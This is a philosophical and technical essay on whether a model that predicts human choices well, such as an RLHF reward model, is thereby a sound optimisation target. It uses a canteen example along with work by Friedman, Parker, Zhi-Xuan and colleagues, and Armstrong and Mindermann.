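# Whether a model that predicts human choices well stays valid as an optimisation target

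## Models of human choice and what it means to optimise against one

A choice model takes a set of options and gives the probability that a person picks each one. Marketing researchers use such models to forecast what shoppers will buy. AI developers fit them to people's judgments of machine-written text, then train systems to write text that scores highly. Most choice models give each option a number, called its utility, and predict that people are more likely to pick options with higher utilities. A model of this sort is called a preference model. Researchers have long disputed whether utilities correspond to anything in a person's head. Many who use the models avoid the dispute by taking an instrumentalist position, which holds that the models are justified by their usefulness, above all by how well they predict.

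A model of human choice is an adequate predictor if its forecasts are accurate enough for a stated use on a stated range of situations. It is an adequate target if whatever a stated optimiser finds by maximising its score is good enough by the standard that matters. Whether an adequate predictor is also an adequate target depends on how people build these models and on what an optimiser does with the score.

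### A model of someone's dinners

Suppose Ana eats dinner at the same canteen every weekday. For two years the till has recorded the dishes on offer each evening and the one she took, and an analyst fits a preference model to that record. The model computes a dish's utility from its ingredients, salt, fat, chilli, portion size and price, rather than storing a utility for each dish by name. It can therefore assign a utility to any dish described in these terms, including dishes nobody has ever cooked.

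The kitchen can enter next week's menu into the model and see how likely Ana is to want each dish. By repeating this for every regular, the cook can work out how much to buy. Or the kitchen can connect the model to a recipe generator and search for the dish with the highest score.

Turning utilities into probabilities takes a rule, and the usual one is logistic. For two dishes A and B with utilities u(A) and u(B),

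P(Ana picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B)))).

When two dishes have equal utilities, Ana picks each 50% of the time. She picks the one with the higher utility about 73% of the time when the gap is 1, 88% when it is 2, and 95% when it is 3. Because only the gap matters, adding the same constant to every score doesn't change any prediction, as Lambert (2025) points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The cook can't use the risotto's utility of 2 to predict Ana's choice without also knowing that the curry's utility is 1.

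On a longer menu, each dish's probability is proportional to the exponential of its utility. If risotto has a utility of 2, curry 1 and soup 0, the model predicts about 67 risottos, 24 curries and 9 soups in a hundred dinners. Removing the soup leaves the ratio of risotto to curry at about 2.7 to 1, so risotto rises to about 73 dinners in a hundred. Luce's choice axiom requires this ratio to stay the same whatever else is on the menu.

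The two-option rule is called the Bradley–Terry model, and the general one is called Boltzmann rationality, after a distribution in statistical mechanics. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) writes the general rule with a "rationality parameter" that multiplies every utility. When the parameter is zero, the person chooses at random, and as it grows, the person comes closer to always taking the option with the highest utility. The paper also mentions an alternative, the random-utility model, in which people always take the best option but their utilities vary randomly from one occasion to the next. If that variation follows a Gumbel distribution, the two models give the same formula, so choice data alone cannot distinguish them.

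### Fitting the model and checking it

The till recorded only Ana's choices, so the analyst has to infer her utilities from them. The standard method is maximum likelihood, which adjusts the model until the choices she made come out as probable as possible. In practice, software minimises a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the option she picked. Suppose the model gives risotto a utility 1 higher than curry. The penalty is then 0.31 for each evening Ana takes the risotto and 1.31 for each evening she takes the curry. A model that gave every pair even odds would have a penalty of 0.69 every time. The software averages the penalty over the whole record, adjusts the parameters slightly to lower it, and repeats.

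A reward model is the same kind of choice model, but it uses a neural network, and developers use its score to train or steer an AI system. To build one, they take a language model, replace its output layer with one that yields a single number, and train it on pairs of responses to the same prompt, where a human labeler has marked the better response. The training penalty is the same as in Ana's example, with texts in place of dishes.

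Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, used a reward model of this kind to build InstructGPT, an OpenAI system that answers instructions instead of merely continuing text. They hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine responses per prompt. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairs, and pairs from one ranking overlap heavily. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass, learning quirks of the training examples that did not carry over to new ones. Processing all the pairs from a prompt together prevented this. Judgments can also come from users. Lambert, in *Lecture 9* of the course that accompanies the book, describes a 2025 ChatGPT update that drew partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

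To test whether a fitted model predicts choices, the analyst sets some choices aside before fitting and checks the model on those. Held-out accuracy is the share of the reserved comparisons in which the person picked the option with the higher score. Reserving Ana's orders from next month tests whether the model predicts choices on new evenings, and reserving a colleague's orders tests whether it predicts the choices of new people.

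Ouyang and colleagues split their labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the unseen labelers' choices with 69.6% accuracy, against 72.4% for labelers whose judgments were used in training. In *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback*, Stiennon and colleagues (2020) trained reward models on summaries of Reddit posts and tested them on summaries of news articles, where the larger model agreed with labelers 66.5% of the time.

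These figures are better than they look, because people often disagree. Labelers on the news summaries agreed with one another 66.9% of the time, and the InstructGPT training labelers 72.6%. A model can match individuals more often than they match each other by always predicting the more popular response. In the InstructGPT case, it could do so up to about 84% of the time, if the labelers are interchangeable and every pair is equally contentious. No model gets to 100%, because part of what it is predicting is noise.

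Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the gaps between utilities. Multiplying all of Ana's utilities by ten leaves the model's ranking of every pair unchanged, and so its accuracy, but the model now predicts with near certainty that she will choose risotto over curry. This would matter to a cook using the forecast to order rice. For forecasting demand, the average penalty on held-out choices is a better check than accuracy because it increases when the model is overconfident.

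### Searching for the highest score

Once somebody sets out to maximise the score, it becomes a proxy for the true value, the standard by which people will judge the result. For Ana's dinners, the true value might be how glad she is the next morning to have eaten the dish. The till record does not determine the true value, so somebody has to specify it.

An optimiser also needs a policy, a rule for producing outputs or actions, to supply candidates. The base policy is the one in use before optimisation begins. In the canteen example, it is a generator that writes recipes for typical canteen dishes.

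The simplest way to optimise is best-of-n, in which the canteen draws n recipes from the generator, scores each with the model of Ana, and cooks the one with the top score. Lambert stresses in *Lecture 2* that this method only filters the generator's output and leaves the generator unchanged. The canteen selects more heavily as n grows, from serving the generator's first recipe at n = 1 to discarding 99 recipes for every one it cooks at n = 100.

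Researchers measure how strongly such a procedure optimises by the KL divergence between the new policy and the base policy. This is the average, over the new policy's outputs, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each output is under the new policy than under the base policy. It is zero when the policies are identical, and its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. For example, if one in ten of the base policy's recipes contains chilli, and the new policy produces only those recipes, in the same proportions as before, each becomes ten times likelier and the divergence is log 10, or about 2.3 nats. People often call this measure "KL distance", though Lambert notes that it is not a true distance; for one thing, swapping the two policies generally changes the result.

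For best-of-n the standard formula is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

We can derive the formula by ranking every recipe the generator might write by score, with rank u running from 0 (the lowest) to 1 (the highest). A single draw is equally likely to land at any rank. The best of n draws lands at rank u with density n·u^(n−1), because the other n − 1 draws must all fall below it. That density is also the ratio of a recipe's likelihood under best-of-n to its likelihood under a single draw, so the KL divergence is the average of its logarithm under best-of-n, which is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. The average of log u is −1/n, so the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

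The table gives the formula's value for a few choices of n and the chance that the selected recipe outscores a fresh one from the generator. That chance is n/(n + 1) when no two recipes tie.

| n | KL divergence (nats) | Chance of outscoring a fresh draw |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 67% |
| 10 | 1.40 | 91% |
| 100 | 3.62 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 99.9% |

The formula is only an upper bound on the divergence, though researchers treated it as exact for years. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* and used a toy case to show how loose the bound can be. Suppose the generator can write only two recipes, each with probability one half. Selection can at most return the better one every time, which doubles its probability, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as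 n increases. The formula is close when each output is so improbable that the n draws are unlikely to contain repeats. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, obtained the same bound with a different proof that also covers continuous outputs.

Because the divergence grows with the logarithm of n, reaching 10 nats by best-of-n would take about 60,000 recipes for every dinner. Reinforcement learning avoids generating so many for each dinner by changing the generator so that it ordinarily writes high-scoring recipes.

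Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the procedure to language models in a form that later work kept. People picked the best of four responses, and the researchers fitted a reward model to these choices, then trained the language model against it with reinforcement learning. Ouyang and colleagues added an initial stage in which the language model learns to imitate answers written by people. The usual recipe for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) therefore has three stages: imitation, reward modelling and reinforcement learning.

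The last stage is a loop. The policy receives a prompt and writes a response, and the reward model scores it. The training software then subtracts a charge for straying from the base policy:

net reward = score − λ × log(probability under the current policy / probability under the base policy).

An algorithm, typically proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts the policy to make responses with a high net reward more probable, and the loop repeats with the updated policy. Over many responses, the penalty averages λ times the KL divergence. Stiennon and colleagues used the penalty to keep the policy trying varied outputs instead of collapsing onto one, and to stop it from drifting towards outputs too different from those the reward model was trained on.

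If the loop ran to perfection, each output's final probability would be its probability under the base policy multiplied by exp(score/λ), then rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to 1. If the base policy writes two recipes equally often and their scores differ by 1, the optimised generator writes the higher-scoring one 2.7 times as often as the other at λ = 1, and about 22,000 times as often at λ = 0.1. A recipe with zero probability under the base policy stays at zero, whatever its score.

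Most RLHF systems still used a KL penalty in 2026, but it has been disappearing elsewhere. Lambert reports in *Lecture 10* that many recipes for reasoning models leave it out, as do the developers of GLM-5 and Kimi K3, two large Chinese models, in training for long tasks with software tools. Reasoning models trained this way often get their reward from an automatic check of the answer, without any model of human preferences.

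### What the search can cost

Regret is the true value lost by acting on the proxy instead of the true value. Suppose the generator drafts a hundred recipes. The next morning, Ana would rate the best of them 9 out of 10, but she would rate the one with the model's top score 7. Serving that recipe gives a regret of 2. For a policy, regret is the highest average true value that any policy within the optimiser's reach could attain, minus the average true value of the policy it settled on. Regret is measured in units of true value, so a high score does not by itself reduce it. In the recipe example, the model's ranking affects regret only through which recipe comes top. If that recipe is also the best, regret is zero, however badly the model ranked the other 99.

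Held-out accuracy, by contrast, is an average over whatever pairs the tester chose. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines a reward model's accuracy only with respect to a stated distribution of output pairs. Benchmarks generally use a fixed set of pairs that people or AI systems have already ranked. During reinforcement learning, the reward model scores only outputs from the current policy, which changes in response to the scores.

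In the canteen, the same difference lies in how the menu is chosen. When the kitchen forecasts demand, the cook has already chosen the dishes, and the model assigns a probability to each. When the kitchen optimises, the model's scores determine which dish Ana is served and, under reinforcement learning, which recipes the generator drafts next. Optimising therefore also determines which options the model has to score.

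## The instrumentalist defence, premise by premise

The instrumentalist defence began as an argument about forecasting. Extended to AI systems that optimise a learned score, it has four steps:

1. A model is justified if it serves its purpose.
2. Preference models predict people's choices well.
3. So preference models are justified.
4. So an AI system may maximise the score of a preference model.

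Economists worked out the first three steps over several decades. AI developers added the last, mostly without arguing for it.

### Judging a theory by its predictions

In 1953 the economist Milton Friedman argued that we should judge a theory by how well it predicts, even if its assumptions are unrealistic. The textbook theory of the firm supposes that businessmen calculate marginal costs and revenues, and other economists had objected that they don't. Friedman replied with the example of an expert billiard player. We can predict the player's shots by supposing that he solves the equations of motion before each one. He doesn't, but he wouldn't be an expert if his shots differed much from the ones the equations give. In Friedman's view, firms likewise behave as if they maximised expected returns, because competition ruins those that fall too far short.

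The theory of the firm has some support besides its track record, because competition tends to drive out firms that don't maximise profit. Preference models of individual people mostly lack that support. Ana can keep choosing dinners she regrets and still eat at the canteen, so the case for modelling her as a maximiser has to rest on how well the model predicts her choices.

Friedman did not think a good forecasting record justified using a theory for every purpose. His example was the formula for the distance a body falls in a vacuum. It works for a heavy ball dropped from a roof, although the air pressure there is about 15 pounds per square inch, but it fails badly for a feather dropped from the same roof. It also fails for a ball dropped from an aeroplane at 30,000 feet, where the air is thinner. We could not tell these cases apart by asking whether 15 is close to zero, the pressure in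 a vacuum. We have to find out where the formula works, and Friedman counted those conditions as part of the hypothesis.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman, one of Friedman's best-known critics, compared this method to buying a used car after a test drive without looking under the bonnet. The drive is good evidence of how the car will do on similar roads. A buyer who plans to cross a desert has reason to inspect the engine, because there is no record of how the car does there. Likewise, the realism of a theory's assumptions is evidence of how the theory will do in untested circumstances. An optimiser that invents new dishes constantly puts the model of Ana in such circumstances.

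### Preferences as patterns of choice

Friedman's argument leaves open what a preference is. Revealed preference theory identifies preferences with patterns of choice, so there is no hidden mental quantity to be wrong about. Paul Samuelson started this programme in 1938, hoping to rid economics of utility, which nobody knew how to measure. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) recounts how the programme ended up making utility functions easier to obtain. Hendrik Houthakker showed in 1950 that sufficiently consistent choices have the same implications for demand as the older theory of preference. Sydney Afriat showed in 1967 how to construct a utility function from a finite list of choices. Economists now fit such functions to choices from observed menus and use them to predict choices from unobserved ones.

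Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, defends the approach on philosophical grounds. On her reading, "Ana prefers risotto to curry" means only that Ana chooses risotto, or would choose it, when she can have either. People choose out of habit, impulse, duty or long deliberation, and psychologists disagree about how each of these works. Researchers have also applied decision theory to rats and pigeons. A model that ignores how people or animals arrive at their choices can cover all these cases, provided the choices are consistent. The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer go further, arguing that economic models exist to explain choices, so evidence from brain scans can neither confirm nor refute them.

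The usual objection is that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. In Beck's example, Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi, believing it is avocado. An observer who concludes from this that Sam likes wasabi by the spoonful will predict her next meal badly. Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts that a modeller must take beliefs into account when describing the options, but argues that preference itself can still be understood in terms of behaviour.

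This concession seems small when the model is used for forecasting, but it is larger when somebody optimises for the model's score. If the model scores options as they appear to the chooser, wasabi that looks like avocado gets the same score as avocado. An optimiser can then raise a dish's score by changing how it looks, without improving what is in it.

A second objection is that if preferences simply are choices, they cannot cause choices, since nothing causes itself. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that the objection assumes the wrong view of explanation, and that a theory can explain by unifying many facts. That kind of explanation is enough for forecasting, but someone who intends to change the options needs to know what the change will cause.

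Other philosophers hold that preferences are real mental states. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, give them the same status as electrons, which nobody observes directly either. Beck adds that we can define a mental state by its causal role and still ignore the underlying mechanism, so the advantages Thoma describes do not require reducing preference to behaviour. But even if preferences are real, it does not follow that we should maximise a model because it forecasts choices well. Sam's preference for what was on the spoon may have been a real mental state, but it rested on a mistake about what the spoon held.

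### How well the models predict

Some AI alignment researchers use the instrumentalist defence openly. *What are we assuming about utility functions?*, a post on a forum for such researchers, describes a "human utility hypothesis", which holds that utility functions are often a useful model of human preferences for safety research, even though people sometimes hardly seem to pursue goals at all. The post calls the hypothesis vague and defends it mainly on the grounds that most of economics rests on it. A commenter accepts utility as a first approximation but complains that too many economists build on it without looking for a better one.

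Another commenter would rather use utility theory than prospect theory to represent human preferences in alignment work, even though prospect theory, which builds in known quirks such as people's extra weight on losses, does better in experiments. The commenter's reason is that there are arguments that a coherent agent ought to satisfy utility theory's rules, and no such arguments for prospect theory. This position is reasonable, but it gives up the claim that utility functions are justified by how well they predict.

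Models predict human choices well, and they are improving. Reward models already match the judgments of labelers they weren't trained on about as often as labelers match one another. In 2021 Joshua Peterson and colleagues collected people's choices on almost 10,000 pairs of gambles and fitted neural networks to them. With that much data, a network that valued each gamble separately predicted choices less accurately than one that could process both gambles together.

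In 2025 Marcel Binz and colleagues extended the approach well beyond gambles with Centaur, a version of Meta's Llama language model further trained on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments. The transcripts contain more than ten million choices by over 60,000 people. On participants left out of the training data, Centaur's average penalty was about 0.44 per choice, against 0.56 for the models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments. A model would get the same penalties by giving the option each person picked a probability of 64% every time, instead of 57%.

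Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues objected that Centaur does things no person could. In a short-term memory test, it recalled up to 256 digits, while people usually manage about seven. So a model can predict held-out participants well in familiar experiments but fail to model people when the task changes.

So the premise about prediction holds for choices resembling the data, but the best predictors are often not strictly preference models. Centaur continues a transcript, and Peterson's better network let the value of one gamble depend on the other. An optimiser needs a score that it can compare across candidates, and neither model assigns each option a fixed utility. Developers could still maximise the predicted chance that people pick an output over some fixed alternative, but their choice of alternative might change which output wins.

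### A different purpose

The philosopher Wendy Parker has developed the idea in the first premise, that a model is good relative to a purpose. On one of her definitions, a model is adequate for a purpose in a type of use if people who use it that way are very likely to achieve the purpose. A type of use includes the users, their method and the circumstances. In one of her examples, forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center might use a model of storm surges, the rises in sea level near a hurricane, to predict whether the water will pass a dangerous level within 48 hours. If their predictions were reliable, that would show the model is adequate for those forecasters, following their usual procedure, in a climate like today's.

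A change of method alone can make a model fail. For example, a simplification in a forecasting model may magnify errors in the input measurements, so the model can succeed with one way of measuring and fail with another. Climate scientists already judge their models separately for each purpose. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) describes how they gave some recent models less weight, or none, when estimating future warming, but not when estimating some other variables.

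Parker's account supports the first three steps of the instrumentalist defence once we specify that preference models are justified for forecasting choices like those in the data. The last step changes the purpose to producing good outcomes, and the method from scoring given options to searching for new ones. Suppose a town uses the storm-surge model to search for the cheapest sea wall that keeps the simulated streets dry. The forecasters' record is some evidence that the wall will hold, but they never tested the model on walls chosen because the model predicted they would work.

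We can now state the two kinds of adequacy exactly. For an adequate predictor, we fix a distribution D of choice situations, a measure of forecasting error and a tolerance ε. The model M is an adequate predictor if

average error of M over situations drawn from D ≤ ε.

For an adequate target, we fix an optimiser O, a true value V and a minimum acceptable level v. The model M is an adequate target if

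V(π) ≥ v for every policy π that O may settle on when it maximises M.

Here V(π) is the average true value of the policy's outputs. Someone worried about rare disasters could use the worst output instead of the average. Because training involves chance, a practical version would require the inequality to hold with high probability, as Parker's "very likely" suggests.

The definition of an adequate predictor does not involve O or V, so we cannot tell from ε alone whether the model is an adequate target. A model can also be an adequate target without forecasting well. The overconfident model of Ana, with every utility multiplied by ten, still ranks the same dish first. Adequacy also depends on the optimiser. A model that works well for choosing among ten recipes may work badly for choosing among a million, so the claim that a reward model is "good" is incomplete unless it specifies the optimiser.

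Developers who publish reward models for others to use cannot fill in that half. They can report a model's held-out accuracy, but only those who later train against it know which optimiser they will use and how they will judge the result. Wallis (2026) makes a related point in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, using an example from microbiome research to argue that adequacy for a purpose can stop being a good way to evaluate a data model when one group generates the data and another uses them.

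Zhi-Xuan and colleagues separate these claims in describing what they call the preferentist approach to alignment. One of its theses, a descriptive one, is that people behave approximately like agents maximising a utility function. Another is that AI systems should maximise the satisfaction of a person's preferences. Somebody can accept the descriptive thesis and reject the one about AI, but researchers often do not spell out the difference. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and rely heavily on preferences as a stand-in. They built the sample from papers citing four influential works, including the InstructGPT paper, so it probably leans towards research on learning from preferences.

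### Actual choice, informed choice and welfare

The true value V could be what people would actually choose among the optimiser's outputs, what they would choose if they were well informed, or what is good for them. These three are easy to confuse.

Suppose the recipe generator produces a curry that tastes light but contains a day's worth of salt. The model gives Ana a 90% chance of choosing it over the risotto, but when the canteen offers both, she takes the curry only four times in ten. This is a prediction error by the standard of actual choice, and the till has recorded the evidence needed to correct it. If the model predicted every such choice correctly, including those between dishes nobody has cooked yet, the top-scoring dish would be one that Ana tends to choose over any other.

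Suppose she does take the curry nine times in ten, but only twice in ten when the menu states its salt content. The 90% forecast was exactly right for the menu she saw, but the curry is a poor result by the standard of informed choice. Two more years of records from menus that omit the salt content would only increase the model's confidence that she will choose it.

The analyst could instead collect choices from menus that list the salt, and then forecast informed choices the same way. This works if someone knows which facts matter and Ana can take them in over dinner. It is harder when a labeler has to compare two long programs, either of which may contain a fault that nobody has found. If asked to choose again, the labeler would still not know about any such fault.

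Even with better information, Ana may not choose what is good for her. She might know all about the pudding and take it whenever it is on the menu, yet be better off at a canteen that served none. Her choices between puddings would never reveal this. If she could choose between canteens, that choice might reveal it, but she could misjudge that too.

Hausman argues that people's preferences are evidence about their welfare, but that satisfying those preferences is not what makes their lives go well. The evidence is good only when people are choosing for their own benefit, know the relevant facts and judge them competently. Ana may order the lentils because she objects to killing animals. She has made no mistake, and no further information would change her mind, but she was not trying to benefit herself. Treating her order as evidence of what is good for her would therefore be a mistake, however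 accurately a system predicted it.

Many economists would object to separating choice from welfare so sharply. According to Thoma (2020), welfare economists commonly start from the ideal of deferring to a person's own view of what is good for her and overriding it only for the sake of others. On that ideal, informed choice is closer to welfare. Neither is the same as what Ana puts on her tray at six in the evening, because what she wants to eat then may conflict with her own view of what is good for her.

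If maximising the model's predictions leads to a result that people would not actually choose, a better predictor could therefore fix the problem, at least in principle. But even a model that predicts choices perfectly can lead to a result that people would not choose if they were informed, or that is bad for their welfare. An instrumentalist who defends maximising has to say whether the result should be judged by actual choice, informed choice or welfare.

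### Preferences and the reasons behind them

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make a deeper criticism, which is that a preference only ranks two options and doesn't show why someone ranked them that way. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values such as health, honesty or beauty, and that a model without those reasons is unlikely to extend someone's preferences to new options in ways the person would endorse. Ana may take the soup because it is cheap or because it is good for her. As long as the cheap dishes are also the healthy ones, the kitchen can predict her order without knowing her reason. But a generator that searches for new dishes can make soup that is cheap and unhealthy, or healthy and expensive, so its model has to include her reason.

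Their alternative divides a decision into three stages: evaluate, commensurate, and decide. People first assess the options on each value separately. To judge whether an action is helpful, for instance, they have to work out what the other person was trying to do and whether the action advanced it. They then weigh the values against one another to rank the options, leaving some pairs unranked when the values can't be weighed. Finally, they act on the resulting ranking.

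Forecasting and maximising differ most plainly on pairs of options that people do not rank. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone choosing between a democratic country, where she risks poverty, and a materially secure one without political freedom. She may think neither is better without thinking they are equally good. If people in her position split evenly, a Bradley–Terry model assigns the two countries equal utilities, and its forecast of 50% is correct. If one country then offers a small relocation grant, most people who were torn remain torn, and the utility gap rises to perhaps 0.04. The forecast moves to 51%, which is still about right, but a system that simply maximises utility sends everyone to the country with the grant.

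This criticism is convincing about what utility functions leave out. It is less clear that the three-stage model would make a better target, because Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose it as a research direction and do not test it against preference models in an optimiser. For AI systems with a broad remit, they would change the target altogether, to standards suited to the systems' social role, such as the ideal of a good assistant. They argue that the people affected should negotiate and agree on these standards.

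### What the instrumentalist can reply

An instrumentalist can answer that a model's usefulness depends on its purpose. Friedman never claimed that the formula for falling bodies would work for feathers. Someone who follows him can say that preference models must be shown to work as optimisation targets, and that they may do so only for weak optimisers. This seems to me a correct reading of Friedman, but it gives up the argument that a model is a valid target because it predicts choices well.

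Once a model is used as an optimisation target, the relevant evidence is how the optimised outputs turned out, so somebody has to judge them by a stated standard. People who accept only choices as evidence can check whether the outputs match what people actually choose and, with some effort, what they would choose if informed. They cannot check whether the outputs improve welfare unless they define welfare as one of those two kinds of choice.

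The other reply is that every rival target also requires modelling. If an AI system is to follow the ideal of a good assistant, somebody still has to write down or learn what a good assistant does, and a training process needs some signal of how closely each output conforms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede much of this. They write that every representation of preferences trades off how much it can express against how easily people can learn and compute with it. Utility functions are useful partly because they are compact. A complete list of comparisons between possible histories of the universe would be impossibly long and would give little guidance in a new situation.

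One commenter in the forum discussion takes the point further, suggesting one might argue that replacing inconsistent preferences with a consistent utility function loses little, since nobody can fully satisfy them anyway. Another commenter responds with the example of a parent who loves their children and also likes chocolate. At any given moment the parent is more likely to be fed up with the children than with chocolate, but would want an AI system to give the children priority.

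A standard preference model can get this backwards, because it infers the strength of a preference from its consistency. Suppose the parent picks chocolate over fruit 90% of the time, and an evening with the children over an evening alone 60% of the time. The logistic rule turns these into utility gaps of about 2.2 and 0.4. Both forecasts are accurate, but a system that can grant only one of the two wishes, and decides by adding up utilities, will supply the chocolate rather than the evening with the children.

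## Why accurate prediction does not settle what is best to do

A system can forecast the parent's choices correctly and still be wrong about how much the parent cares about chocolate, or about which of two options a person wants more. Suppose Ana's canteen adds a choice of dessert or fruit, and she takes the dessert 70% of the time. Under the logistic rule, this implies a utility gap of log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, in favour of dessert.

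Habit could explain Ana's choices equally well. The desserts are next to the till, and she may reach for one without thinking, even though she likes fruit more. If she prefers fruit by 0.5 and habit adds 1.35 towards dessert, the total is again 0.85 in favour of dessert.

| Explanation | Utility of dessert minus fruit | Habit towards dessert | Forecast for dessert | Better dish to serve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
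| Taste | 0.85 | 0 | 70% | Dessert |
| Habit | −0.50 | 1.35 | 70% | Fruit |

The two models assign the same probability to every choice, so they predict any set of held-out evenings equally well. But if the kitchen orders only dessert or only fruit, the models imply opposite orders. Serving dessert leaves Ana 0.5 worse off per evening if the habit explanation is right, and serving fruit leaves her 0.85 worse off if the taste explanation is right.

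The conflict disappears if the kitchen judges dishes by what Ana chooses, because a dish she takes out of habit then counts the same as one she likes.

Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, gives the general form of the example:

log-odds of choosing A over B = default + attention × (value of A − value of B).

Value here means how the person would rate an option after considering everything relevant. Attention is how strongly the difference in value affects the choice. The default is any influence on the choice unrelated to value, such as habit or the order of the options. For Ana's dessert, the default is 1.35, attention is 1 and the difference in value is −0.5. Xing proves that an analyst cannot use choice frequencies to separate the three terms, because the analyst can pick any values and any amounts of attention, then solve for defaults that reproduce the observed frequencies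 exactly.

A model can predict people's choices well even when those choices partly reflect habit. If labelers prefer a familiar format by a fixed amount, a Bradley–Terry model adds that amount to the score of every response in that format. It can then predict their choices perfectly and still rank a badly reasoned answer in the familiar format above a better one in another format.

### Any set of wants fits any behaviour

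Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer, from what someone does, the reward function they are pursuing, meaning how much they value each action in each situation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behaviour alone cannot settle this. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which is a rule that turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and all of their biases. An observer sees only the policy π that results:

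p(R) = π.

Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows the person's policy π perfectly, so further observation would teach the observer nothing. Even then, for every reward function R there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. One such planner ignores the reward function and always outputs π, so someone with this planner would behave the same way whatever they wanted.

Some ambiguity is harmless, such as a constant added to every reward, but ambiguity between wants and errors is much worse. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever policy a system follows, some reward function makes its regret at least half of the largest possible. In the canteen, if either dish might be better by 1, always serving dessert could lose 1 an evening. Tossing a coin could lose 0.5 on average, and no rule can guarantee a smaller loss.

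A natural response is that nobody would believe in a planner that ignores what the person wants. Statisticians often deal with far-fetched explanations by preferring simple ones, so Armstrong and Mindermann test whether simplicity helps. They measure it by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. Three far-fetched explanations turn out to be about as simple as any explanation can be:

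- The person wants nothing and follows π regardless.
- The person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what they do, with a reward of 1 for each action that π prescribes and 0 for any other.
- The person hates doing exactly what they do, and always picks the action with the lowest reward.

Each of these needs a program for π plus a few extra lines. No alternative can be much shorter, because applying any compatible planner to its reward function also yields π. A believable account of Ana's tastes, habits and oversights would probably be longer, because its planner has to include the size of effects that distort people's choices. For example, psychologists have found that the last digits of people's social security numbers can shift what they are willing to pay for goods, and that the effect is stronger for chocolate than for wine.

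Ruling out the three far-fetched explanations doesn't solve the problem, because every believable explanation has a counterpart in which every reward has the opposite sign. The counterpart's planner reverses the signs back before it does anything else, so the behaviour is the same and the program is hardly any longer. We therefore cannot use simplicity to tell whether someone pursues a good life and makes mistakes, or pursues the opposite and makes the opposite mistakes.

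The theorem that any reward function fits any behaviour is beyond dispute, but the results about simplicity assume a reasonable programming language, in which steps such as reversing a sign take little code. The claim that believable explanations are longer than far-fetched ones is a conjecture, but the mirror-image result does not depend on it.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that working out what someone wants requires "normative assumptions" about what people tend to want or what counts as a mistake. People often agree about what someone else wants because they already share many of these assumptions.

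In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong goes further and argues that a preference is an interpretation we adopt in order to satisfy it, not a fact about the person. We attribute beliefs and goals to people, by contrast, in order to predict them. The commenter Veedrac objects with a comparison to temperature. A scale that gives hotter things higher numbers is as simple as one that gives them lower numbers, but on either scale some things are hotter than others. Similarly, Veedrac argues, people really do like some things more than others.

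The analyst can't tell from the till record whether Ana likes fruit more than dessert, though Veedrac may well be right that there is a fact about it. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* calls preferences that give the same forecasts "prediction-identical". An instrumentalist can forecast with either of two such models without caring which is right, but has to choose between them in order to maximise, and predictive success gives no reason to prefer either.

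### Evidence that could break the tie

Systems for inverse reinforcement learning usually assume that people are rational apart from random noise. Steinhardt and Evans show that this assumption can lead to badly wrong conclusions. In one of their simulations, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. A rational person who cared about finishing would start at once, so after six days of delay, a system that assumes noisy rationality assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the task. When she finally does it, the system attributes the whole episode to noise and returns to roughly its initial estimate. A system that also allows for the possibility that Alice gives too much weight to the present never assigns a high probability to her not caring.

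Mistakes about what people know have similar effects. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a system that assumes they knew the opening hours may infer that they wanted a walk.

Better forecasts could expose some of these mistakes, because the café-goer will probably stay at home once told that the café is shut. But Steinhardt and Evans also describe Bob, a long-term smoker who would go on smoking even if a treatment could reliably make him stop. A model that assumes Bob values smoking predicts his choices accurately across a wide range of imagined situations. People might still conclude, from what they know about addiction, that he is addicted and does not value smoking.

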